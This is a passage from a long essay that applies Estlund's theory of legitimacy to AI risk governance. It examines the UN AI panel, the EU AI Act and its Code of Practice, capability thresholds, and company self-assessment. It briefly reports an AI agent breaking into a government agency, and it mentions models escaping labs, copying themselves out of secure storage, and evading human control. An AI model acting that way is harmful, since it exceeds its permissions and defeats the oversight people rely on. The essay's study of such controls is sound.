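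That separation is probably the most useful feature of the brief. People can check an account of what the agents did against logs and other investigations, whatever they think about extinction. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) reports that Bengio made the same distinction at the launch, between what scientists know and what can only be "plausibly extrapolated" from it, where experts still disagree. Barral warned at the same event that "investing in fear" does not help. Her employer competes with OpenAI and could be bound by rules that followed from the brief, so a critic could suspect her of bias in either direction. The published disclosures matter more than guesses about her motives.

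The brief and the International AI Safety Report also support each other less than they seem to. Bengio has led both projects, and the UN panel's preliminary report cites the International AI Safety Report for several claims, including that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The two are therefore not independent in the way that mattered for the collider reviews, and treating them as verdicts from two panels partly counts the same verdict twice.

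### Verdicts without rules

Neither AI body can bind anyone. The United Nations' *AI explained* describes the UN panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The resolution asks UN agencies to consider the panel's work but does not require states to act on it. The panel's members present their annual report at a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose chairs write a summary. The resolution also excludes military uses of AI, so the panel could not assess a dangerous system that a state was building for its armed forces. The main binding texts on AI, the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights, date from 2024, before the UN panel existed and before the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report. They therefore don't give legal effect to the findings of either, whereas the Paris Agreement gives legal effect to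 the IPCC's methods.

Politicians have still drawn conclusions from the findings. At the launch of the preliminary report, Guterres told governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that 22 countries declared on the day of the September brief that AI must remain under human direction and control. Guterres noted their call to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution would turn verdicts into rules, and for that it would need authority that the panel doesn't have.

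Donald Trump told the General Assembly that month that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*. A few days later the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but agreed on nothing that would slow development. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* reports that AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford University, concluded in November 2026 that years of international consultations had brought no progress, because summit declarations have no legal force. It adds that AI100's experts criticised the United States and China for treating AI as a race they had to win.

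The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), by the former negotiator Tony Oweke, describes a fragile balance on such panels. Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, and scientists must be free from political influence to be credible. The climate panel leans towards the governments and the AI panels towards the scientists. Neither kind of panel has so far persuaded a powerful government to act against its wishes.

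### Whether a government's refusal is a qualified objection

Estlund wrote about the citizens of one political community, and his qualified points of view belong to people. A state has no conscience, and its government speaks for citizens who disagree with one another. A government's refusal to join a body like the UN panel therefore counts as a qualified objection only if a person with the same reasons would have a qualified point of view.

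The American delegate gave two reasons in February 2026. She called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and she said the UN should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The first reason is close to Estlund's question to the expert, "what makes you boss?", and someone could raise it whatever the panel reported. But it is an objection to a power the panel lacks, since the panel only writes reports. The objection would become serious if states ever made a threshold depend on the panel's findings.

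The delegate's second reason can mean two things. It could mean that Americans are entitled to stay ahead whatever the danger to everyone else, which comes close to the outlooks that Estlund disqualifies, such as a belief in one's right to rule others. It could also mean that restraint would give the lead to a less careful rival, which is a claim about consequences that a reasonable person can hold.

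Governments' votes are also weak evidence of acceptability in Estlund's sense, so the count of 117 states to 2 is mainly evidence of diplomatic support. A government might reject a procedure that all the qualified people in its country would accept, or sign a treaty to which many of its citizens have good objections. China, Russia and Iran each have a national on the UN panel, but their citizens had no say in this through a free election.

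Still, states have one reason of their own for refusing to join. A citizen who dislikes a national law can vote against the people who made it, but she can hardly change an international body's rule except through her own government. A government that refuses because its people would lose control over the rule is defending something that matters in Estlund's theory, which requires a justification for unequal power that everyone qualified can accept.

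This reason is weaker when the refusing state exposes other people to danger. According to the Center for AI Safety, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese announced in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government agency in June. Australians have no vote on how the United States regulates OpenAI, so if Americans can object to a rule they can't vote on, Australians can object to this risk on the same grounds. A default of no international rule satisfies only the Americans. Lister's point about defaults applies between countries as much as within one.

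### Whether normative consent can bind a state

International law mostly depends on actual consent. A treaty creates no duties for a state that stays outside it. Under normative consent, someone who wrongly refuses to agree can be bound as if she had agreed. A state that wrongly rejected an AI body could therefore still be under its authority.

Estlund's argument for juries starts with a need that everyone shares, and a sceptical government can't easily deny that there is one here. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 0.05 per cent, the expected number of deaths is about four million (0.0005 times eight billion people), so even a sceptical government has reason to want some system for managing the danger. But it doesn't have to accept this system, just as the people in Estlund's example wouldn't have to accept trial by lottery. The UN panel is less than a year old. Its members haven't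 estimated the probability that a threshold would depend on, and the forecasters who have tried couldn't show that their method works for extinction. A state therefore does nothing wrong if it refuses to promise to halt training whenever such a body reports a serious risk.

Whether a state's refusal is wrong also depends on what other states do. The people in Estlund's example set up their courts together, and each promises to do a share of a common task. If one of the two leading AI powers stops and the other carries on, the one that stopped puts itself at a disadvantage, and the danger may hardly fall. Each can therefore go on indefinitely saying that the other's refusal makes its own reasonable. A promise to join if the other does, with a way to check that it has, would remove this excuse. A state that refused to make even this conditional promise would have a much weaker defence, and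 its refusal would be the best candidate for one that is wrong.

Whether a refusal is wrong also depends on how much the body asks. Suppose the only duty were to warn other countries when an AI agent has escaped from a laboratory and may be attacking their computers. It is hard to think of a qualified reason to refuse, and states could accept the duty without agreeing about the risk of extinction. The United States and China have already agreed to a channel for such incidents. A duty to give outsiders access to unreleased models would be harder to impose, because a state could reasonably fear for its secrets, and a duty to stop training would be the hardest to impose. Normative consent might therefore bind a state to some parts of an arrangement while leaving it free to reject others.

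Poorer states have another reason to refuse. The panel's preliminary report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. When the Assembly created the panel, the spokesman for the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, asked for developing countries to be fully included. It may not be wrong for a state to disobey a procedure it had no part in designing, even if the procedure is good. The UN panel is more inclusive than the International AI Safety Report, whose advisory panel represents 29 nations.

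Normative consent creates a duty without giving anyone a right to coerce. If the same holds for states, a country that wrongly refused to join an AI treaty would be failing in a duty, but the treaty's members would still need a separate justification for sanctions. In the beef case, the United States could retaliate because Europe had signed a treaty that allowed retaliation. Against a state that had signed nothing, the members would have to rely on a procedure that no qualified point of view could reject, or on a right to defend themselves that doesn't depend on any procedure. They could also set conditions for foreign developers who want to sell in their markets, which is how the European Union's rules reach American companies.

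## The European Union's rules for assessing the most capable AI models

The international AI panels only write reports, but the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Such a model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. For the most capable of these models, the Act prescribes a process for assessing the danger. It doesn't estimate the probability of catastrophe or require companies to accept anyone else's estimate. Of the procedures considered so far, this one comes closest to binding AI rules based on a process.

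### Which models count as dangerous

The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The legal definition, included in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, is a risk that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most powerful models, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread widely. The impact may come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to things like public health or security.

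Nobody could apply that definition just by looking at a model, so the legislators added a measurable test. *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would pass that threshold in under twelve days. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing.

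A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company can argue at the same time that its model is an exception because of its "specific characteristics". These arguments must concern what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission isn't persuaded, the duties apply.

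A developer can use this right of reply only to dispute how the general rule applies to its own model. It can't argue that no AI model could cause a catastrophe, since that would apply equally to every other model, and the legislators have settled the general question for legal purposes. The burden of proof is also on the developer, whereas in the beef hormone dispute Europe had to produce an assessment before it could restrict anything. Lister's point about defaults helps to justify this difference, as does the fact that the developer holds most of the evidence about its own model.

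The weak point is the computing threshold. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted the EU's guidance on these duties say they wrote it for only 5 to 15 companies. They warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years, most of them far from the frontier. This would be the kind of predictable failure Monaghan describes, because anyone can foresee that computing will get cheaper. A recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya shows that the legislators did foresee it and wanted the threshold adjusted over time. The Commission has the power to change it, but the threshold was still 10²⁵ in the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026.

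The threshold can also miss dangerous models, since a clever developer could build one with less computation. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria it must consider, including the model's size and training data. A company whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" rather than repeat its earlier objections, which seems fair.

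### Alerts from the scientific panel

Designation can also start with an alert from scientists. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that advises on the Act. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk, it may send a "qualified alert" to the Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, under the European Commission's *Article 90*. An alert needs at least a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.

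An alert allows the Commission to investigate after informing a board of member states' representatives, but it doesn't require an investigation or restrict anyone. This keeps the experts from becoming bosses, in Estlund's terms, though it also means that officials can ignore a sound warning. Because the panel decides by majority, it can act without the agreement that slows the climate panel down. However, an alert needs to contain only the facts, the reasons and a contact for the company, so its readers might not learn whether 31 experts supported it or all 60 did.

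### From a list of dangers to a decision

Article 55 places four duties on companies whose models pose systemic risk. They must test their models, including by attacking them; assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*); report serious incidents; and protect the models against theft. The article describes these large tasks only briefly, so the Commission had experts write a Code of Practice, a voluntary text that explains how to comply. Its Safety and Security chapter covers these four duties.

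A company that follows the chapter first writes a Framework, a document describing how it will manage systemic risk. Before releasing a model, it then works through a full assessment. It must consider four dangers in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

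The company must also look for other risks, using a longer list of examples, from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. For each risk, it gathers background information, tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. It can express this estimate as a range of percentages, a position in a grid, or a word such as "moderate".

The company makes its own estimate of the risk. A developer who puts the chance of losing control at 0.05 per cent can record that figure, give her reasons and carry on. But she can't leave loss of control out of the assessment, because it is on the list of risks she must consider. Her position is roughly the jailer's, since she has to test for a danger she considers negligible because a procedure requires it.

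The release decision depends mainly on what the model can do. For each of the four listed dangers, the company must define measurable capability "tiers", including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must justify its claim that these tiers keep the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin for errors such as tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities. It may go ahead with developing or selling the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and withdraw it if necessary.

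This avoids much of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction probabilities, because people who disagree about extinction can still agree on whether a model broke into a test network. They may disagree about what the break-in means for the world.

The company also has to estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached, and it may use surveys and group forecasts. The outcomes will be known within months or a few years, so officials could score each company's forecasting record over time, which wasn't possible with the extinction tournament. They would need to interpret the record carefully, though, because a company partly controls whether its own forecast comes true.

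### What the AI Office gets to see

The company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must include the company's test results and its reasons for going ahead. Two requirements would help anyone who suspects the report hides problems. The company must include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only the reassuring ones. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification "would no longer hold", so it can't say that only a catastrophe would change its mind.

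Companies may redact the report only where national security law requires it, so they can't withhold studies from the regulator as confidential, as the United States and Canada did in the hormone dispute. The public doesn't see this evidence. Companies publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

The Code also sets deadlines for a first report once a company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident:

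| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The duty to report incidents resembles the duty to warn, which even a sceptical state could hardly reject, and a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. Incidents are also the best available check on the companies' assessments. If a model keeps causing harm that its developer called very unlikely, even people who never shared the AI Office's worries have a reason to distrust that developer's method.

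The Code exempts a company from some duties, including the use of outside testers, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference may be a model that went on sale before the Code existed, provided it meets further conditions, such as that the company knows enough about how it works. So a company can sometimes defend a new model by comparing it with one that never went through the procedure. An old model's record in use is evidence about everyday harms, but only weak evidence about rare ones.

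### Who wrote the Code and how they handled objections

According to Booth and Woolslayer's *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed. Nine of the 13 spent nine months on the Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists Yoshua Bengio among them, so the Code isn't fully independent of the two international AI assessments either.

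The chairs published successive drafts and asked for criticism. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they describe communicating their reasoning as one of their central priorities at that stage. In the Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they report refining the commitments after reviewing the feedback, and invite a last round of comments through a survey, working groups and workshops for the companies that would be bound. Publishing reasons helps critics, because a reason is easier to challenge than a bare rule. But the final text doesn't show whose objections changed it.

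Booth and Woolslayer work for HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which reward people for finding security flaws. They say the drafters adopted many of HackerOne's recommendations, and the final chapter does list bug bounties among its examples of useful monitoring. Bug bounties are probably a good idea, but people can still fairly ask whether commercial interests shaped the Code, whatever they think about the danger.

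### Which companies refused to sign

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. Google signed but complained that the Act and the Code might slow AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and objected to the rest, especially the copyright rules. No Chinese developer appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories.

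None of these complaints depends on a view about the probability of catastrophe. Kaplan could have made his even if everyone had agreed that the risk was 5 per cent, so it passes the test for an objection to the procedure. Estlund takes this kind of objection seriously because it concerns whether unelected experts added duties that the legislators hadn't approved.

The Commission replies that signing the code is voluntary. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, and that signing doesn't guarantee compliance. This answers most of Kaplan's complaint, but perhaps not all of it. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describe the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models, and as a minimum standard of practice. Officials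 who have one detailed standard will naturally measure other approaches against it.

Meta remains subject to the Act even though it refused to sign the Code, so refusing to sign is different from refusing the EU's authority. Signing is closer to agreeing to a standard procedure than to consenting to the authority behind it.

### The outside evaluators

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes the Code's rule on outside testing as a response to the old worry about companies assessing their own safety. It also regards the published summaries as a clear improvement, since several developers had previously released no safety framework.

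The rule requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access they should get, including access to the model's internal workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It also gives two exceptions to the requirement, one for a company whose model is comparably safe to an existing one and one for a company that has made reasonable efforts to find an evaluator and failed. The second exception could apply often, since few people have the skills to do the testing.

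The drafters define independent evaluators as those who don't depend on the company financially or in its management, and who are free of its control in reaching conclusions. Evaluators who study a model after its release may publish their findings, and the company can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days or retaliate against them. The 2008 safety review of CERN's collider included no comparable protection for CERN scientists who doubted it.

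But the company chooses the evaluators it uses before release, and only has to explain its choice. An evaluator who hopes for more work has a reason to be agreeable, even if she doesn't depend on any single contract. The evaluators also have a narrower task than the red team Calogero wanted for colliders. In the Code, red-teaming means attacking the model to see what it will do. The Code gives no outside group the job of arguing that a company's definition of acceptable risk is too lax.

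### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Officials can now demand information, examine a model and have it withdrawn from the market. They can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

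Two days before the powers started, the Commission opened a channel for reporting infringements, described in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The channel is open to companies that build their own products on someone else's model, but not to members of the public who feel endangered. These companies often notice problems early, though they may hesitate to complain about a supplier they can't do without.

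Officials have been enforcing the rules for only two months, which is too short a time to judge how strict they will be. A fined company can take the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which can review the whole decision. Judges could then examine how the assessors reached their conclusion, which they never got to do in Wagner's lawsuit.

Much depends on whether the AI Office can understand what companies send it. The drafters asked the Commission to expand the Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also complained that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier of AI. If the Office filed Model Reports without the staff to read them critically, it would resemble Estlund's careless jurors.

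### Audits and companies' findings about themselves

Illinois has chosen a different check, a state law that will require yearly independent audits from 2028. These audits are harder to avoid than outside testing that a company may skip if it can't find a tester, but their value depends on what the auditor may question. An auditor who checks only whether a company kept its own promises can catch broken promises, but would pass a company that made weak promises and kept them.

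The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic each set danger thresholds in their own policies and decide for themselves whether a new model has crossed one, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks under its policy. The company also decided how to respond, and two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of customers.

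An invented example shows how much more believable a finding like OpenAI's is than a reassuring one would have been. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold. She believes that a developer eager to sell would admit to a crossing 60 per cent of the time and would falsely announce one only 1 per cent of the time. If the developer announces a crossing, she should be about 98 per cent sure that it happened (0.6 ÷ 0.61). If the developer announces that the model is below the threshold, she should still think there is a 29 per cent chance that it isn't (0.4 ÷ 1.39). With an evaluator who was right 95 per cent of the time in both directions, that chance would be 5 per cent.

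So self-assessment works least well when the company reports that its model is safe, which is the finding that allows a normal release. The example may also overstate how trustworthy announcements of danger are, since a company can gain from a reputation for building very powerful models.

### A company that sets its own threshold

By Estlund's standard, the EU's procedure does well where Kappel's candidates failed, because the sceptical developer doesn't have to trust anyone's probability, or an expert panel whose members she thinks are biased. The elected European Parliament and the member states' governments made the law, so its defenders can also answer "what makes you boss?", which the forecasters could not.

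People who worry more about AI have a better complaint, which is that the company that wants to sell the model decides how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two companies run the same 50 simulated cyberattacks, and each finds that its model succeeds in 25. The first set its critical tier at 20 successes, so it must add safeguards. The second set its tier at 35 and can carry on, even though both followed the procedure. Similarly, a court that let defendants write the standard of proof would have some value in finding facts, but few people would accept its verdicts.

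The same complaint would apply if the two companies had been very cautious, so it doesn't depend on disliking the result. It also concerns a value judgement about how much danger is worth accepting for the benefits of a new model. A developer knows more than anyone about her model, but this gives her no special knowledge of how much risk other people should bear. This is the fallacy Estlund finds in rule by experts, except that here the expert is also the party being regulated.

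There is evidence that companies would use this freedom badly. Murphy and Matthews (2026) argue in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that ordinary scores for likelihood and impact depend heavily on subjective judgement, and that teams have an incentive to call risks manageable because a high score delays the product. They propose replacing the scores with 64 observable factors, such as whether anyone has tested a system for bias. Their list, which is mainly for organisations outside the AI industry, would make assessments easier to check, but someone would still have to decide which factors count and how much.

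Scholars writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute object on broader grounds. They draw on earlier work on corporate self-regulation, which found that companies lack independence, represent few people without an economic stake in them, and tend to filter out information that doesn't fit their routines. They also doubt that testing models is the right method. After Hurricane Katrina, the United States spent $14.5 billion on flood defences around New Orleans, but weakened public services and decaying infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. They argue that harm from AI likewise comes from how people and institutions use a model, which its developer can't see in a laboratory. This argument is stronger for manipulation than for a model that escapes from the laboratory.

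In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) raises a related doubt about social media companies that have copied public institutions by writing detailed rules and setting up appeals, as Meta did with its Oversight Board. He thinks these procedures can reduce arbitrary decisions but can't justify the company holding the power at all. Abiri, unlike Estlund, treats legitimacy as a matter of what people believe, and people can believe in an institution that has no right to rule. His argument still applies, because a sound process inside a company doesn't give it the right to choose everyone's level of risk.

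### The answers from Brussels and its supporters

Defenders of the procedure have several replies. The first is that only the companies could do the work. The Knight scholars report that other researchers hold this view because the companies have far more expertise and money than the state. This is a good reason to let companies run the tests, but a weak reason to let them choose the threshold, which doesn't require a large engineering staff.

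A better reply is that companies' discretion is limited. They must justify their tiers to the AI Office, use methods that are at least "state of the art", and leave a safety margin. The Act also allows the Commission to order safeguards or withdraw a model if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The public authority therefore makes the final decision, and the company's threshold is more like a proposal.

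This helps considerably, but two gaps remain. First, the drafters define "best practice" as whatever the companies with systemic-risk models accept as best. They expect the state of the art to go further, but the starting point is the industry's own habits, which is close to the capture that Amodio fears. Second, the Commission has not published a figure for how much risk is too much, so an official who withdrew a model would have to choose the limit after seeing the result. Kent objected to the same sequence in the collider reviews.

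The drafters could answer that it is too early to fix a number. They describe finding ways to make these models safe as an "evolving challenge", and want companies to be able to use better methods as they appear. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, which allows action before the science is complete. Flexibility seems right for the tests, but a flexible threshold favours whoever chooses it. The drafters' proposal to review the chapter every two years would let officials set provisional limits and correct them.

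### People outside the Union

The AI Act aims to protect against harmful effects "in the Union", according to its first article in the copy kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory. Under the Code, a risk counts as systemic only if it has a significant impact on the EU market. The risk of a model helping to rig an election outside the EU might therefore not meet the definition, but the risk of a global catastrophe clearly would, since Europeans would be among the victims.

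The EU's rules bind companies wherever they are based, as the AI & Data Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes, but only if they offer their models in the EU. A company that enters a market knowing its rules has come much closer to consenting to them than a citizen has to the government they were born under. It can also leave, though the EU is a large market to give up. American developers had some say in the procedure because they took part in the drafting workshops, but they could not vote on the law.

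People in Nairobi or Jakarta had no vote on the EU's rules and will mostly have had no voice in them. The EU isn't ordering them to do anything, so it doesn't need authority over them, and they would hardly object to being made safer. Their complaint is about where the threshold for acceptable risk is set. If an American company decides under European rules that its model is safe enough, it will probably sell the same model in Indonesia. The EU didn't create the danger from that model, but officials who approve the company's reasoning make that reasoning more credible abroad, and they are answerable only to Europeans.

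Supporters hope the rules will spread beyond Europe. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker presents the code as a step towards a global standard, and the drafters call it a starting point for one. They also want the AI Office to share what it learns with other governments, subject to trade secrets and security. The Commission's case for regulating these models, as quoted by ASIS International, includes the danger that they make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, which would not be confined to Europe.

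Copying the Code elsewhere would give other countries the same tests, but companies would still choose the thresholds unless each government set its own. The rules would also not cover a developer that never sells in a country with such a law. People in both Nairobi and Brussels are as exposed to that developer's mistakes as they were before the EU acted.

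## What features the cases show a procedure would need

The European rules bind companies without requiring them to believe anyone else's estimate of the danger, but they let each company decide how much danger is acceptable. The other four procedures also have gaps. People who would have to obey a rule on advanced AI can ask the same six questions about each procedure.

| | Extinction tournament | Collider reviews | Beef hormone case | Climate and AI panels | EU rules for AI models |
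|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessors? | The organisers | The laboratories that wanted the experiments | Each government chose its own, and the WTO panel chose its advisers | Scientists elected by governments (climate); the UN General Assembly (AI) | The companies, which also pick their outside testers |
| Did anyone record dissent? | Yes, as a spread of forecasts with reasons | Not the reviewers; critics published separately | Yes, and a minority view could support a rule | Climate reviewers' comments are public; the UN's AI panel names no dissenters | An alert from the scientific panel needn't give the split |
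| Could anyone check accuracy? | Only on short-range questions | Only roughly, since no disaster followed | No; judges reviewed the reasoning | For some findings, such as the glacier date | For incidents and forecasts of capabilities |
| Who set the threshold for acceptable risk? | Nobody | Nobody beforehand | Each government | Governments and courts, elsewhere | Each company, subject to the Commission |
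| Did the result bind anyone? | No | No | Yes, by treaty | Only where a treaty or court adopted it | Yes, companies that sell in the EU |
| Did those who rejected the verdict accept the process? | Some praised its openness but rejected its use in policy | Wagner never got a hearing on it | Largely, though Europe kept its ban | Some governments approved the climate findings and then resisted them | Too early to tell; Meta refused the Code but remains under the Act |

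Only the WTO and the EU bound anyone, and neither told the parties how large the risk was. The forecasters, physicists and scientific panels issued findings for everybody, but nobody had to act on them. So none of the five settled a disputed fact and then required people who still disputed it to act on the answer, as Estlund's jury does. The Dutch climate judgment came closest, because a court turned the IPCC's range into an order, but the Dutch government had not disputed the science.

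The cases therefore provide evidence only about parts of a procedure, not the whole. They also differ in too many ways to show which part led Europe to return to the WTO after losing.

### What each feature is worth

There is a strong case that whoever has the most at stake should not choose the assessors. CERN and the AI companies both chose the people who checked their work, and the complaint about this would stand whatever the checkers found.

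People chosen from outside the companies may still be unrepresentative. A government looking for experts on catastrophe would probably turn first to the academic field that studies human extinction. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) describes this field as unrepresentative in its values and membership. Its most influential school combines transhumanism (the view that radically enhanced forms of life are worth exploring), total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should decide at least some choices). Few people hold all three views. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and a disproportionate share of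 its funding comes from millionaires and billionaires.

Whether a panel drawn from the field reports 5 per cent or 0.05 per cent, a developer can object that the panel is unrepresentative. This is an objection to the procedure, and it doesn't show that the field's estimates are wrong. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that being unrepresentative doesn't affect whether the school's philosophy is right.

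A procedure could let each side strike a fixed number of candidates, as lawyers can in American jury selection. This would remove the most distrusted candidates and still leave a panel. An unlimited veto would fail, since in the hormone case at least one party objected to every available candidate with extensive expertise in risk analysis.

Recording dissent takes little effort and helps a good deal. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, examine what AI developers do when the people who label their data disagree, for instance about whether a post is hateful. Majority voting deletes the minority's answer and averaging dilutes it, so the finished dataset often has no record of the dispute. Models trained on such data have wrongly flagged posts in African American English as toxic. Fazelpour and Fleisher treat this loss of disagreement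 as a fault in the process that is worth fixing whatever the outcome. A risk panel that publishes only its majority's finding has the same fault.

Publishing a split in opinion could give a reluctant government an excuse to do nothing. But the WTO's judges let governments act on a respected minority opinion, and governments can do so only if someone has written it down. Fazelpour and Fleisher add that disagreement is more useful when people exchange their justifications as well as their judgements, so the record should include reasons as well as numbers.

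Being able to check accuracy is less useful than it seems. In all five cases, people could check claims closely related to catastrophe, but not the estimate of catastrophe itself. A poor record on those claims can reveal a bad assessor, but a good record doesn't show that someone's extinction estimates are reliable, because the tournament's best short-range forecasters leaned towards neither high nor low estimates of that risk. Any verdict should still include checkable claims, so that someone who rejects it could later be proved right.

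The feature most often missing is a threshold for acceptable risk that a public body set in advance, as Kent wanted for the colliders. Such a limit can become outdated, and the EU's computing threshold is already at risk of this. Giving the limit an expiry date would be a better solution than having no limit.

Europe could also return to the WTO with new evidence, and that right probably did a lot to keep it in the system. The losing side can more easily accept a verdict it may reopen. To prevent endless relitigation, a panel could copy the EU's rule that a company seeking reassessment must give new reasons.

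### Experts who assess and citizens who authorise

An expert panel whose findings have legal force is a small epistocracy, so by Estlund's standard its claim to expertise must be one that no one with a qualified point of view can deny. Otherwise, people outside the panel can ask why its members should have that authority instead of them.

He tests this on the literacy tests that once kept many Black Americans from voting. Even if officials adjusted such a test until the people who passed it matched the population in race, class, sex and religion, he thinks a citizen could still reasonably worry that literacy goes together with some other bias that nobody has looked for. He admits that he has no further argument for this, but he sees no other good basis for rejecting the test. The same worry applies to a panel balanced by nationality and employer, as the UN's is. Its members may share a taste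 for speculative argument, or a fondness for technology, that distorts their judgement as much as their knowledge improves it.

Cerovac (2021), in *Re-Reading Estlund*, offers a reply that would preserve a role for experts by distinguishing making a decision from authorising it. Estlund defines democracy as the collective authorisation of laws by the people subject to them, which leaves open who works out the content of those laws. Members of parliament already have far more influence over legislation than other citizens do, and Cerovac considers this fair because everyone had an equal vote in choosing them. Experts could hold special power on the same terms, because citizens or their representatives had appointed them, and nobody would have to agree that they know best.

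This answers the charge that the experts have made themselves bosses, but it doesn't yet give the panel any epistemic value. An elected assembly could appoint a panel of astrologers by a fair vote, and their verdicts would be no better than a coin flip. So a defender of the panel still has to claim some competence for it. She can claim that an elected assembly that hears both sides and can replace the panel will do better than chance at finding suitable people, which is a weaker claim than that these 20 people know how dangerous AI is. The sceptical developer can judge the weaker claim by how legislatures have appointed drug regulators or air accident investigators, without relying on her own opinion of AI.

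A weaker claim is easier to accept but supports less. If the assembly is only a little better than chance at choosing assessors, Monaghan's objection to barely reliable courts applies to the panel it appoints.

Authorisation must also be more than a formality. If legislators can't follow the panel's reasoning, they will approve whatever it sends them, and the experts will rule in practice. One safeguard is for legislators to decide in advance the questions that need no technical knowledge, such as how much risk is acceptable, and leave the panel only the rest.

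Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, doubt that equal votes are the best protection against existential catastrophe. Most voters know little about politics, because learning more takes time and hardly ever changes a result. Partisan groups can punish members who moderate their views, and politicians prefer benefits that voters will see before the next election. Porter and Gibbons compare their doubt to that of a man at the races who sees one horse limp past with three legs in casts and knows nothing about the others. He has reason to doubt that this horse will win every race, though the others could be in worse shape.

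They don't claim to know which system would do better, and they recommend experimenting with several. This barely weakens Estlund's position, since he never says that democracy is the best conceivable procedure. But their argument suggests that an elected body would accept too much risk from dangers that lie beyond the next election. It would probably do better if it set the limit on risk in general terms, before any particular model had investors and jobs depending on it.

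Cerovac's reply also works best inside one country. The world's citizens do not elect, by equal votes, any body that could authorise a global panel, and the UN General Assembly gives India and Tuvalu one vote each regardless of population.

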